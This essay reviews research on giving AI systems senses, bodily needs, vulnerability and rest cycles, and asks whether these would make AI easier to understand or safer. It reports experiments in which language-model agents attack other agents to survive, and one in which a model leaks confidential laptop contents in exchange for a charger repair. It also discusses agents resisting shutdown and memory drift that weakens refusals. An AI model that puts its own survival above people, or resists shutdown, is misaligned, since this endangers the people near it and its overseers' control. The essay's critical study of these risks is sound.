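More sensitivity can also improve communication. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) found that agents used one word for things that looked alike, even when this made them worse at the task. Making the agents more sensitive to the features that mattered for the task improved their performance. For an AI that sorts mushrooms, this might mean sharpening its perception of the features that distinguish edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and showing people those features too.

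### Success without a shared meaning

All these experiments measured success at a task, but agents can succeed without meaning the same thing. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, placed simulated agents in separate environments to represent an extreme difference in perception. In a simple version, the sender sees a red or a green light. The receiver, in another room, opens or closes a switch. One action is right for each colour, and both agents get the same reward, but neither sees what the other sees or does.

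Pairs of agents learned to earn the full reward every time. But the sender's own response to its signal would have matched the receiver's only 49% of the time.

Suppose red means the switch should be open. Agent A says "bep" for red, and B has learned to open the switch in response. When they swap roles, B says "dax" for red, and A has learned to open the switch in response. Every round succeeds, but if A heard its own word "bep", it would close the switch.

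A third agent exposes the mismatch. If C sees a red light and says "bep", B opens the switch and A closes it. If C says "dax", they do the reverse. All three can succeed only if they use the words in the same way. In groups of three where every agent played with every other, the sender's intention matched the receiver's action 98% of the time. But when a newcomer joined an established pair, the new group averaged a reward of 0.80 out of 1, because the pairs with mismatched meanings could not adapt.

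These agents were very simple, and a person and a language model start with a shared language. Still, people often judge whether an AI has understood them by whether it got the job done. An engineer might work with an AI for a year without trouble while each meant something different by "urgent", and discover this only when a colleague took over. Developers could look for such mismatches by having several people work with the same AI and by giving the AI its own messages to act on.

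Experiments with people are rarer. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 69 people played an online naming game with a computer agent. The person and the agent each saw only part of the information about the objects, and they took turns suggesting names. The pairs became better at sorting the objects as they played. When the agent weighed each suggestion against its own evidence, the resulting names reflected both sides' information better than when it rejected every suggestion. The experiment did not detect an advantage over an agent that accepted every suggestion.

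The difference in perception was useful in this study because the person and the agent each had information the other lacked. Restricting the agent to what the person saw would have left it with nothing to add. But the two can sort objects well together without the person knowing what the agent's names are based on, so the study is better evidence that people and machines can pool information than that they understand each other.

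### Systems that only read and write

A text-only language model lacks human senses more completely than any system in these experiments. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), then at DeepMind, considered systems that can act only by writing to a person. They suggested that such agents might be easier to explain than agents that act physically, because people would find explanations in ordinary language more intuitive than those of a robot.

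They cautioned that an agent needs an incentive to give true and useful explanations, and that its internal workings are probably just as hard to understand as any other agent's. People might also trust it too much or mistake it for a human. The suggestion was an expectation rather than an experimental result, and it concerned how an agent communicates more than what it can sense.

Restricting a model's input to text also makes its claims easier to check. If a model's only source of information about a patient is her written notes, her doctor can read exactly the same S and check every claim the model makes about her. The doctor can't do this for K, because nobody could read all of the model's training data. She may therefore not know why the model rates a symptom as serious, but she can tell whether the patient has it.

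Few leading systems are still text-only in the sense Kenton and colleagues meant. Many accept images and sound, so the doctor may have to judge whether a model has read a scan correctly. Kenton and colleagues noted that someone could connect a language agent's outputs to physical machinery, and developers have since done this with robots. They have also connected models to browsers, email and the command line, so even a system that produces only text can now take actions such as deleting a database.

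Models also write much more than they did in 2021. Many produce long passages of reasoning before they answer, and an agent that works on a software project for a day may leave thousands of lines of records. People can read this text, but few have time to, and the written reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer.

Text could still be useful as a common format for other sensors. If the AI's heat sensor sent its readings as lines such as "stone 3: 61°C", the person at the table could read the same lines. She could learn what "zib" meant by comparing the word with the numbers, and the AI could keep warning her about the hot stones. This would be harder for a camera, since a written description leaves out most of what is in a picture.

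## Would bodily needs and vulnerability make an AI easier to understand and trust?

A robot that can report a stone's temperature can also report that of its own motors. People share similar information when they say they are hungry or tired, and it explains much of their behaviour. If a colleague snaps at you in the afternoon and you know she skipped lunch, you probably won't conclude that she dislikes you. Needs also give a creature its priorities. According to *Shared worlds, shared minds*, organisms learn what matters to them by sensing their internal bodily states. An AI with needs might therefore be easier to understand, and might have its own reasons to be careful.

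A need is more than a reading, though. A car's fuel gauge shows how much petrol is left, but the car does nothing to get more, whereas a hungry animal looks for food. A gauge may be enough to help people understand a system, without also giving the system something to protect, as a need would.

### Signals about the system itself

Kadambi and colleagues first argued for internal embodiment in 2025 and published a later version of the argument in the journal *Neuron* in April 2026. They propose persistent internal signals that could track energy, heat stress, arousal, uncertainty and processing load. These signals would rise and fall over time and change which actions were rewarding for the system. In people, similar bodily signals also affect attention and memory. A language model has little that corresponds to them, because most of what carries over from one reply to the next is the text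 of the conversation.

The researchers expect bodily needs and vulnerability to make AI safer. In UCLA Health's summary, the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni, a senior author, says that an AI without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation or behave consistently. McNulty (2026) adds in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* that a system with internal embodiment might hold back an answer or look for more information instead of guessing.

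Suppose a pharmacy uses a chatbot, and two of a patient's records give different doses of the same drug. The conflict raises a variable that tracks the chatbot's uncertainty, and the variable stays high for the rest of the conversation. When it is above a certain level, the chatbot refers all questions about the dose to the pharmacist. An impatient customer can't change this by insisting. If the pharmacist can see the variable, she knows why the chatbot stopped answering.

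This works only if the variable rises when the chatbot is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't require the chatbot to need anything. A need to keep uncertainty low could backfire, because the chatbot could satisfy it by ignoring one of the records.

Engineers already build such gauges into robots. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* describes a fault-detection method in which a robot predicts its sensor readings after each command and compares them with the actual readings. If the robot commands its elbow to bend to 40 degrees and the sensor shows 25, the arm may have hit something or a motor may be failing.

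Kadambi and colleagues' main example of what AI lacks concerns perception rather than bodily needs. They showed several models a picture of dots marking the joints of a human body. One model's answer compared the dots to a constellation, and even the best model failed when the picture was turned by 20 degrees. Having a body may help with such pictures, since people born without typical arms had trouble recognising arm actions from moving dots. But newer Gemini models recognised the upright figure much better than an older one did, and this improvement did not require hunger or fatigue.

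The researchers also propose tests of internal embodiment. In one, a system exposed to stressors such as pain might have to keep its energy and temperature stable by resting or looking for food, even when this interfered with its task. Another test would put several systems together, let the internal state of one affect the others, and record whether they helped each other.

Self-monitoring is harder to test, because a model can criticise its previous answer just by rereading it, without monitoring its internal state. What a model says about itself can also be wrong. DeepSeek's model, for example, commonly told users who asked that it was ChatGPT. Kadambi and colleagues point to a method called SelfIE, which feeds a model's internal numbers back to it and has it interpret them in ordinary language.

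These tests would measure the system, not its users. To find out whether needs make a system easier to understand, researchers could ask people to predict when a delivery robot will interrupt a delivery to recharge. One group would watch a robot that has learned to seek charge but has no display, and another would watch one that follows a fixed rule and shows its battery level on a screen. If the second group predicted better, the screen would have helped more than the learned need for charge.

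### Rewarding a return to balance

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a number called the reward to indicate how well it is doing. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a reward based on bodily needs. An outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body back towards balance:

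r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Here Hₜ is the internal state at time t, such as the blood sugar level. The drive, D, measures how far that state is from its set point, the value the body tries to maintain. The reward is the amount by which the drive falls.

Suppose a robot's set point is a battery charge of 80%, because keeping the battery full wears it out. The table shows the reward when the drive equals the distance from the set point and when it equals that distance squared. Distances are in tens of percentage points.

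| Change in charge | Reward using distance | Reward using squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 4 − 2 = 2 | 16 − 4 = 12 |
| 60% to 80% | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 80% to 100% | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

With the squared version, the same amount of charge is worth three times as much to a robot at 40% as to one at 60%, just as a hungry person values the first slice of bread most. Charging past the set point brings a negative reward. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, use the same kind of formula for animals' appetite for salt, where an animal that already has enough finds more salt unpleasant.

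A set point limits what the robot has reason to pursue. If its designers rewarded it for every unit of charge, it would have a reason to stay on the dock forever, but a set point of 80% gives it a reason to leave at that level. Someone who knew the robot's set point and current charge could also make a fair guess at what it would do next.

### From staying alive to caring for others

Christov-Moore and colleagues want an AI to have more than a set point. They expect certain bodily conditions to produce care. They take these conditions from the philosopher Martin Heidegger but define them in terms of reinforcement learning.

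A living agent is part of its environment, so rain can blur its vision and a fall can break its leg. A typical simulated agent learns from its environment, but nothing there can damage its senses or limbs. Christov-Moore and colleagues would change this, for example by making a simulated robot's vision depend on its energy supply, or by letting its joints wear out.

A living agent can also die. In the paper's terms, it can enter a terminal state, from which no action leads anywhere else. A video game character starts again after it dies, so its death isn't terminal. Death is the extreme case of an irreversible change, but there are many lesser ones, such as breaking a glass jar, which is hard to put back together.

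A vulnerable agent with bodily needs has to keep repairing and refuelling itself. Keeping its options open helps it do this for a long time in a world it can't fully predict. A robot with two charging docks within reach is at less risk of running out of power than a robot with one, even if it never uses the second.

Empowerment is a measure of such options, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. As *Empowerment* (2013) explains, it measures how much influence an agent has on its environment and how much of that influence the agent can perceive. For an agent in state s:

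E(s) = max I(A; S′), over all choices of p(a)

A is the agent's action or series of actions, S′ is the state it senses later, and I is the mutual information between them, as in the example of the hot stones. The term p(a) is the probability of each action, and the formula uses the probabilities that maximize the mutual information. The formula scores a situation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that it doesn't predict what the agent will do.

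Suppose a robot can try to roll north, south, east or west. In the middle of a room, each choice takes it to a different place, so its empowerment over one move is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. At the end of a narrow corridor, three of the four choices run it into a wall and leave it where it was, so it has two possible outcomes and an empowerment of 1 bit. With a flat battery, every choice has the same result, so its empowerment is 0. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high will therefore avoid both dying and getting stuck.

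Christov-Moore and colleagues say that this makes an agent learn how its world works, since it has to know which actions would close off its future. So far, this explains only why the agent would look after itself. The claim that it would also care about others needs the most proof, and the researchers acknowledge the gap: "What remains to be explained is why it should extend beyond the self."

They offer two reasons. Over a long enough period, protecting a partner's options as well as your own may benefit you, because other agents can widen or narrow what is possible for you, and agents that pool their resources can often do more than any of them could alone. They also argue that there is no fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. If an agent can't fully control or predict its own body, a partner it coordinates with reliably may come to count as part of itself.

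The appeal to mutual benefit makes care depend on usefulness. A farmer who needs his horse to pull a plough has a reason to keep it healthy until it is too old to pull. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention eldercare as a use for such agents, but a frail woman with dementia may add very little to a robot's options. She may also be hard to predict and coordinate with, which makes her a less obvious candidate for inclusion in the robot's sense of self than its own charging dock.

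Empowerment also counts good and bad options alike. A robot that can choose whether to lock a patient's bedroom door gains empowerment, and the patient may lose some. As *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explains, designers can restrict the measure to the parts of the future they want the agent to control. Someone would then have to decide to exclude the patient's door.

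Developers could instead make an assistant maximise a person's empowerment directly, without waiting for care to develop from its own needs, but this can harm a third party. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised a user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. An assistant that maximised the sum of the two raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106 layouts, it also reduced the user's reward.

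### Do agents with needs help each other?

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used simulations to test whether agents with bodily needs come to care for others. The simplest simulation imitates an experiment in which one capuchin monkey has food and its neighbour is behind a mesh. At each step, one agent, the Possessor, chooses whether to eat or to pass food to its Partner, which cannot get food for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The simulation restarts if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

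The researchers trained the Possessor under four conditions, with 20 runs of each. In one, it had only its own energy to look after. In another, it could also see the Partner's energy. In a third, it couldn't see the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive counted towards its own:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The last condition combined seeing and coupling.

The Possessor hardly ever passed food when it only had to maintain its own energy, even when it could see that the Partner was starving. When the Partner's drive counted towards its own, it passed food often enough to keep both agents going. It then passed food mainly when the Partner needed it if it could see the Partner's energy, and regardless of need if it couldn't.

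In this simulation, an agent's drive is about 3.00 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high, so feeding a hungry Partner lowers the Partner's drive by about 2.94. Without coupling, the Possessor gains nothing from this and risks going hungry itself. A coupling weight of 0.5 gives it half of that reduction, or 1.47. A hungry Possessor would still gain more immediately by eating, so at this weight it feeds the Partner mostly when it has had enough itself.

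The agents helped because their designers had given them a reason to. Yoshida and Man (2024) concluded in an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, that helping seems to require a motivation beyond the agent keeping itself in balance. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the result as support because it shows that an agent can care for a partner whose needs are coupled to its own. But it doesn't show that self-maintenance leads an agent to form that coupling.

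It doesn't refute their argument either, because that argument is about the long run. In one simulation, both agents could roam a field, and an agent that had an accident couldn't move until its partner fed it. Each might one day need rescuing, so each had some interest in keeping the other alive. Agents without coupling still didn't learn to help. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and training discounted a reward 100 steps away to about 37% of its immediate value, so a reward 2,000 steps away was worth practically nothing. A fairer test would use agents that plan much further ahead.

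Another of Yoshida and Man's experiments bears more directly on understanding. Real animals can't read each other's energy levels, so the researchers gave each agent an outward expression, a list of five numbers that depended on its internal state. Both agents expressed their states in the same way. The Possessor learned to work out its own state from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the Partner. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived in a version where the Possessor had to carry the food to its Partner.

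| Condition | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's state visible but not coupled | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Visible and coupled | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

This is one of the clearest cases of a shared body helping one agent to interpret another. It works because the designers gave both agents exactly the same link between state and expression. A robot and a nurse would not share such a link, so if the robot winced when its processor was busy, the nurse would probably think it was in pain. Helpful behaviour is also weak evidence that an agent has understood whom it is helping, because the untrained coupled agents read their partners' expressions through a random formula and still kept them alive far longer than uncoupled agents did.

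Depending on others may also change how a network represents them. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained small networks on a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, could lose energy and help each other. Networks of a suitable size came to use some of the same internal patterns whether the self or the other was in distress. Networks with too much capacity can memorise each situation separately instead. But the networks learned by copying labelled examples (supervised learning), so the study can't show that needs alone would have led them to help.

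### Language models that run short of energy

Unlike agents trained from scratch on hunger alone, language models have been trained on millions of pages about hunger, greed, murder and self-sacrifice. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models from 2024 and 2025 into a simulated world where moving, and even standing still, used up energy. They told the agents that any agent without energy would die, and that agents could share energy or "attack and kill" others to take theirs, but they didn't tell the agents to survive.

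In the harshest version, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

The agents sometimes stated openly what they were doing. One sent its neighbour the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." This familiar need made the agent's behaviour easy to understand but did nothing to make the agent safe to be near.

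Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure to the north. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When it led through poison that would kill the agent, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. On Kadambi and colleagues' first test, a system would get credit for sometimes putting its own stability ahead of its task, the same behavior that made Masumori and Ikegami's agents fail the treasure task.

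These results warrant caution. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. The instructions mentioned killing, although Masumori and Ikegami report similar behaviour with milder wording. Telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged. The models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Agents may also have avoided the poison because dying there would have stopped them from reaching the treasure.

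Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival habits from human writing. They suggest that societies could use this by giving AI agents resources and support when they cooperate, so that the agents benefit from being aligned. The agents in their simulation had energy levels described in text and no training in how to manage them, which is quite different from what Kadambi or Christov-Moore have in mind. But any language model that is given needs will already have been trained on descriptions of how desperate people behave.

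*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could deliver butter around an office by controlling a small wheeled robot at Andon Labs, an AI company. During early development, the robot's battery ran low and its charging dock malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, repeatedly received the instruction to dock.

The model's first reports were useful. They included the battery level (19%), the docking command's timeout, and a recommendation to check whether something was blocking the dock. After about twenty failures, the model was writing pages about an existential crisis, diagnosing the robot with "docking anxiety" and composing a musical about the dock. The later text sounded far more like a creature in need, but engineers could learn less from it about what was wrong. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode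 with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure but went no further.

The episode prompted Sharrock and colleagues to test whether need could make a model misbehave. They led models to believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered a repair in exchange for confidential information from a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, perhaps because it didn't recognise the contents as confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text but told the user where to find the open laptop. They don't report what the same models did with a full battery and a working charger, so it's unclear whether the threat made any difference.

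### Would it let people switch it off?

The central objection to making an AI vulnerable is that a system that needs to survive has a reason to resist shutdown. Masumori and Ikegami cite earlier arguments that even without such a need, almost any goal would lead a capable system to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if it is off. But that reason disappears when the task is finished or someone else takes it over, while a system that values its own survival still has a reason to resist.

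Christov-Moore and colleagues expect mortal agents to be cautious about irreversible actions, and count this as a safety benefit. But by their definitions, the most irreversible event for an agent is its own end, so it would try hardest to avoid permanent shutdown. It might be less cautious about a patient's death, which could leave most of the agent's own options open.

They accept that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. In reply, they suggest that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share our priorities. Their first point has some merit, since an agent that depends on clean water and a stable power supply has a reason not to destroy them. But people who need the same things often fight over them, and an agent could protect the power supply without caring about the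 people who control it. The reply also includes no evidence that vulnerable agents accept correction more readily.

Homeostatic reward may partly solve this problem. Suppose the robot with a set point of 80% runs down to 40% and then charges back up. If its reward depends on the squared distance from the set point, measured in tens of percentage points, it loses 16 on the way down and gains 16 on the way back, for a net reward of zero. A robot already at its set point therefore has nothing more to gain by staying on, and if switching it off only ends its rewards, it has no reason to object. A robot at 40% does have a reason, because it would miss the reward of 16 it could still earn, so operators could let it charge first.

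This holds only if the designers don't add a penalty for dying or a reward for empowerment. But Christov-Moore and colleagues expect mortality and empowerment to produce caution and care. If designers leave them out, the robot keeps its battery charged and can be safely switched off, but the argument that it will come to care about anyone no longer applies.

### Could it suffer?

If vulnerability worked as its advocates hope, it might also make the AI able to suffer. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious experience in machines or knowingly risks doing so. He was concerned partly because developers could copy a suffering system many times.

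A falling battery variable isn't suffering in itself, any more than a falling fuel gauge is, and nobody has good reason to think Yoshida and Man's tiny networks felt hungry. But Christov-Moore and colleagues want to turn a "what" into a "who" whose own condition matters to it. They link threats to an agent's survival to negative feeling and stress, and some of the work they draw on treats such feeling as a foundation of subjective experience. Kadambi and colleagues' proposed tests include pain as a stressor. Metzinger's worry becomes harder to dismiss as these projects approach their stated aims.

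The worry matters even if nobody can produce real feeling, because some helpful behaviour doesn't seem to require it. The coupled agents shared food by following a formula. Designers therefore have a reason to use the simplest mechanism that works and to avoid realistic distress.

Isolation could add to the harm. Shutting a calculator in a drawer does it no harm because it has no interests, but an agent built to keep its options open would have an interest in not being shut in. Confining it would frustrate a drive that its designers gave it. An agent whose needs were coupled to a partner's would be even worse off if its operators kept it away from all other agents. People who favour both vulnerability and isolation would be giving the system a need and preventing it from meeting that need.

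Companies already disagree about how to treat current models, which were not built with needs of this kind. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so the ban is a precaution. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer.

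Suleyman also objects that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). This objection doesn't depend on whether he is right about consciousness. It resembles the objection about shutdown, since a system that learns to value its own welfare may defend it. It applies less to a rule about how customers behave, which a company can enforce without teaching the model anything about its own importance.

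Deliberately making an AI vulnerable would strengthen both sides' concerns. People who share Anthropic's uncertainty would have more reason to think the system could be harmed, and people who share Suleyman's fear would have more reason to expect it to fight back. A gauge that shows a nurse how much charge her robot has left, or how unsure it is about a dose, gives either group little cause for worry.

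## What would rest cycles change?

A rest cycle would make an AI system stop its usual work at regular intervals, even if it had plenty of power and no internal signal like fatigue. The effects would depend on what the system does during the rest, and AI researchers use the word "sleep" for three quite different things.

A rest cycle could mean one of three things. The first is a pause, in which operators stop a system and later resume it from the same state. The second is an offline phase, in which the system takes in little or no new input and reorganises what it has learned. The third is extra computation between conversations, which uses idle time to prepare for likely questions.

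A pause looks most like rest from the outside, because the system does nothing. The offline phase is more like what a person's brain does during sleep, when it sorts memories. Preparing for the next conversation is more like taking work home, which few people would call rest.

### Simulated networks that became unstable

The best-known claim that AI might need sleep comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Using Sinusoidally-Modulated Noise as a Surrogate for Slow-Wave Sleep* (Watkins, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated spiking network, whose artificial neurons, much like those in the brain, fire a brief pulse only when their input crosses a threshold. The network had to learn, without labels, a set of visual features from which it could rebuild the greyscale images it was given. The features were reasonable at first, but the network's connections kept getting stronger until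 some neurons fired continuously and the features became meaningless.

The researchers then made one change, alternating the images with periods of random noise that rose and fell in slow waves, roughly like brain activity in deep sleep. Noise contains no pattern to learn, and the connections of any neuron that responded to it became weaker. Over several cycles the neurons mostly stopped reacting to noise and fired only for some of the images. The network stayed stable and got steadily better at rebuilding images, although the team lacked the computing power to train it to completion.

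Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Artificial brains may need sleep too* suggested that androids might need rest if tests on a brain-like chip confirmed the finding. But Garrett Kenyon, one of the researchers, wrote in Scientific American's *Lack of Sleep Could Be a Problem for AIs* that the vast majority of AI researchers never encounter this instability. Ordinary neural networks keep their activity in check with network-wide calculations that have no equivalent in living neurons.

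### Networks that forget

Sleep might ease another problem in ordinary networks, catastrophic forgetting. A network that learns one task and then trains only on a second often loses the ability to do the first. In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) added a sleep-like phase after each round of training.

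During this phase, they showed the network random dots instead of old pictures. The dots appeared more often where earlier images had been bright on average. A connection became stronger when the neurons at both ends fired in sequence, and weaker when only the receiving neuron fired. In one test, the network learned to recognise half the species in a set of bird photographs, then the other half.

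| Training | Accuracy on first half | Accuracy on second half |
|---|---|---|
| One half after the other | 5% | 95% |
| One half after the other, with sleep | 63% | 45% |
| Both halves together | 85% | 79% |

Sleep restored much of what the network had lost, so its weights must still have held traces of the first half. But it also cut the network's accuracy on the birds it had just learned by more than half, so average accuracy across all the birds rose only from about 50% to 54%. Accuracy rose more on handwritten digits, from 19% to 48%, but another method reached 77% without sleep.

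In a simpler network that learned four small images, sleep worked by weakening the connections through which an old image had been triggering the answer for a new one.

### Why ordinary language models don't need sleep

A chatbot has neither problem in normal use. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes present models as "largely static" after release. A model's weights don't change as it answers questions, so it learns nothing permanent from its conversations and has nothing to consolidate. The paper compares it to a person with amnesia who remembers the distant past and the last few minutes but can't form new long-term memories.

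A language model can forget things when it is trained further. Developers can reduce this by mixing old examples in with the new ones. According to *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, researchers originally saw such mixing as an approximation of what the brain might do during sleep.

### Language models that sleep anyway

Behrouz and colleagues want models to learn permanently from use, and they propose that models alternate between waking and sleep. In the first stage of sleep, the model takes what the fast-changing parts of its network have recently learned and copies it into newly activated weights in the slow-changing parts. It then "dreams" by writing practice material for itself without human supervision. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each piece and rewards the model for pieces that improve the copy's performance.

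*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler process. When text fills the model's short-term memory, the model stops reading and goes over that text several times. It stores the results in a small set of quickly changing weights, then clears the short-term memory. More passes improved its later answers, especially on problems that needed many steps of reasoning. In both designs, sleep comes after a certain amount of text, so a busy model might sleep many times in an afternoon.

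Other methods don't change the weights. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) gave models the background to a problem and, before asking the question, had them work out what might be useful. The models then needed about a fifth as much computation to answer equally well. The method helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. A coding assistant could use it to study a company's software overnight, before programmers ask about it.

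Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a commercial version called dreaming. A model reads an agent's saved notes and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new set of notes with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. It can combine lessons from several agents, much as Cannell imagined pooling the experiences of many copies. Dreaming typically takes minutes to a few hours, according to Anthropic's *Dreams*. It runs as a separate job, so the agent can keep working.

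Even systems that learn continuously may not need to pause. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) describes a network that consolidates memories in whichever units are idle while the others keep working.

### Would a pause help people?

All this research aims to make systems more capable or efficient. Only *The Vision Pathway* directly argues for scheduled rest as a safety measure. It is a short LessWrong post with no experiments, and the forum marked it as falling slightly below its standard for new users. The post proposes a robot whose small battery allows only short periods of activity. During a compulsory sleep, the robot would move new knowledge into permanent storage without overwriting its ethical rules. The post also predicts that low stamina would teach the robot the human concept of fatigue.

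A pause ensures that a system can't do anything while people examine it. If it rests when its supervisors do, it also can't delete a database while they sleep. People don't need a pause to study a version that isn't changing, since an engineer can copy a chatbot's weights, or save a snapshot of a system that keeps learning, and study the copy while the original works. *The Vision Pathway* relies on a permanent log for inspection rather than on the rest itself, and nobody appears to have tested whether regular pauses help people find problems.

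Rest would also break up long stretches of activity, which might matter if a system's behaviour gets worse as it goes on. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that this can happen within a single conversation. In its main scenario, a user with a difficult manager refuses to write a report but keeps talking to the model. The model has inferred that the user badly needs the job, and it infers from the continued conversation that the user would prefer to finish the report before resting. If the model resumed the same conversation after an eight-hour pause, its mistaken idea of the user would still be there. Starting a new conversation might correct it without any pause.

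Resting at night would not by itself give an AI system a sense of the day more like ours, because nothing happens inside a model while it is paused. Unless the software supplies the time, the model can't distinguish a message that arrives after eight hours from one that arrives after a second. Access to a clock would let it work out how much time had passed, without any need for rest.

A shared schedule might still make a few expressions clearer. If an assistant that works all night promises a draft "first thing tomorrow", its user can't tell whether to expect it at midnight or at nine. The assistant could also avoid the ambiguity by giving a deadline, such as "by 9 a.m." Researchers could easily test whether people guess the delivery time more accurately when the assistant keeps office hours, though there is no sign that anyone has.

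### Copies and speed

Rest also does little to keep an AI's activity on a human scale. Two copies that each rest eight hours a day can cover all twenty-four hours if one works from midnight to 4 p.m. and the other from 8 a.m. to midnight. The eight-hour overlap gives them plenty of time to hand over their notes.

Speed makes the limit weaker still. The amount of work a system does in a day, measured in the hours a person would need for it, is:

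human-hours = copies × speed × hours awake

| Copies | Speed compared with a person | Hours awake | Human-hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 10× | 24 | 240 |
| 1 | 10× | 16 | 160 |
| 2 | 10× | 16 | 320 |
| 1 | 10× | 1.6 | 16 |

If a copy works ten times faster than a person, it can do 160 human-hours of work in sixteen waking hours, or four 40-hour weeks of work every day. Eight hours of rest a day reduce its output by a third, which a company can make up for by running three copies instead of two. To limit the copy to sixteen human-hours of work a day, operators would have to switch it off after 96 minutes.

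The rest wouldn't give people much time to catch up either. Suppose a person can check work in a tenth of the time they would need to do it. Checking 160 human-hours of work would then take 16 hours, so two people would have to read throughout the eight-hour rest. A thousand copies would need 2,000 readers. Limiting speed and the number of copies would help these readers more than scheduled rest would.

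### Waking up different

If a system reorganises its memory while it rests, it may use words differently or behave differently afterwards. Human sleep also reshapes memory, and *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* cites evidence that sleep helps people extract the gist of what they have learned. But a nurse can usually count on a colleague to mean the same thing by "urgent" from one day to the next.

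Language models are not yet reliable at extracting the gist. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 turn solved puzzles into written lessons and repeatedly revise them. They tested it on 33 puzzles that it could solve at least once in ten attempts without lessons. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without lessons, 55.1% after one round of revision and 38.5% after ten rounds, when it failed 13 of the puzzles on every attempt. The model had correct solutions to learn from, so bad information can't explain the decline. In a related test on 19 puzzles, updating the lessons after each puzzle did similar damage, but writing them from all the solutions at once did not.

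One cause was that lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. A hospital robot's note not to wake a certain patient before her scan might become a note not to wake patients. If the robot then reported that it had "followed the instructions for the night", a nurse would misunderstand, although the same sentence had been accurate a week earlier. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this gradual change semantic drift and proposes measuring how far an agent's memory has moved from a trusted record.

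Accurate memories can also cause trouble. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's general preferences, such as being careful with money, then set them tasks where those preferences didn't apply. The preferences still affected the actions of all eight models. Someone who didn't know what was in an agent's memory would struggle to work out why it had chosen a cheaper option than the task required.

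Dispositions can change as well. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent draw general strategies from three rounds of its own work on ordinary software problems. With these strategies in its memory, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, even though its weights were the same. They also found that models became less safe after training on self-generated material, which is a reason for caution about Behrouz and colleagues' dreaming stage.

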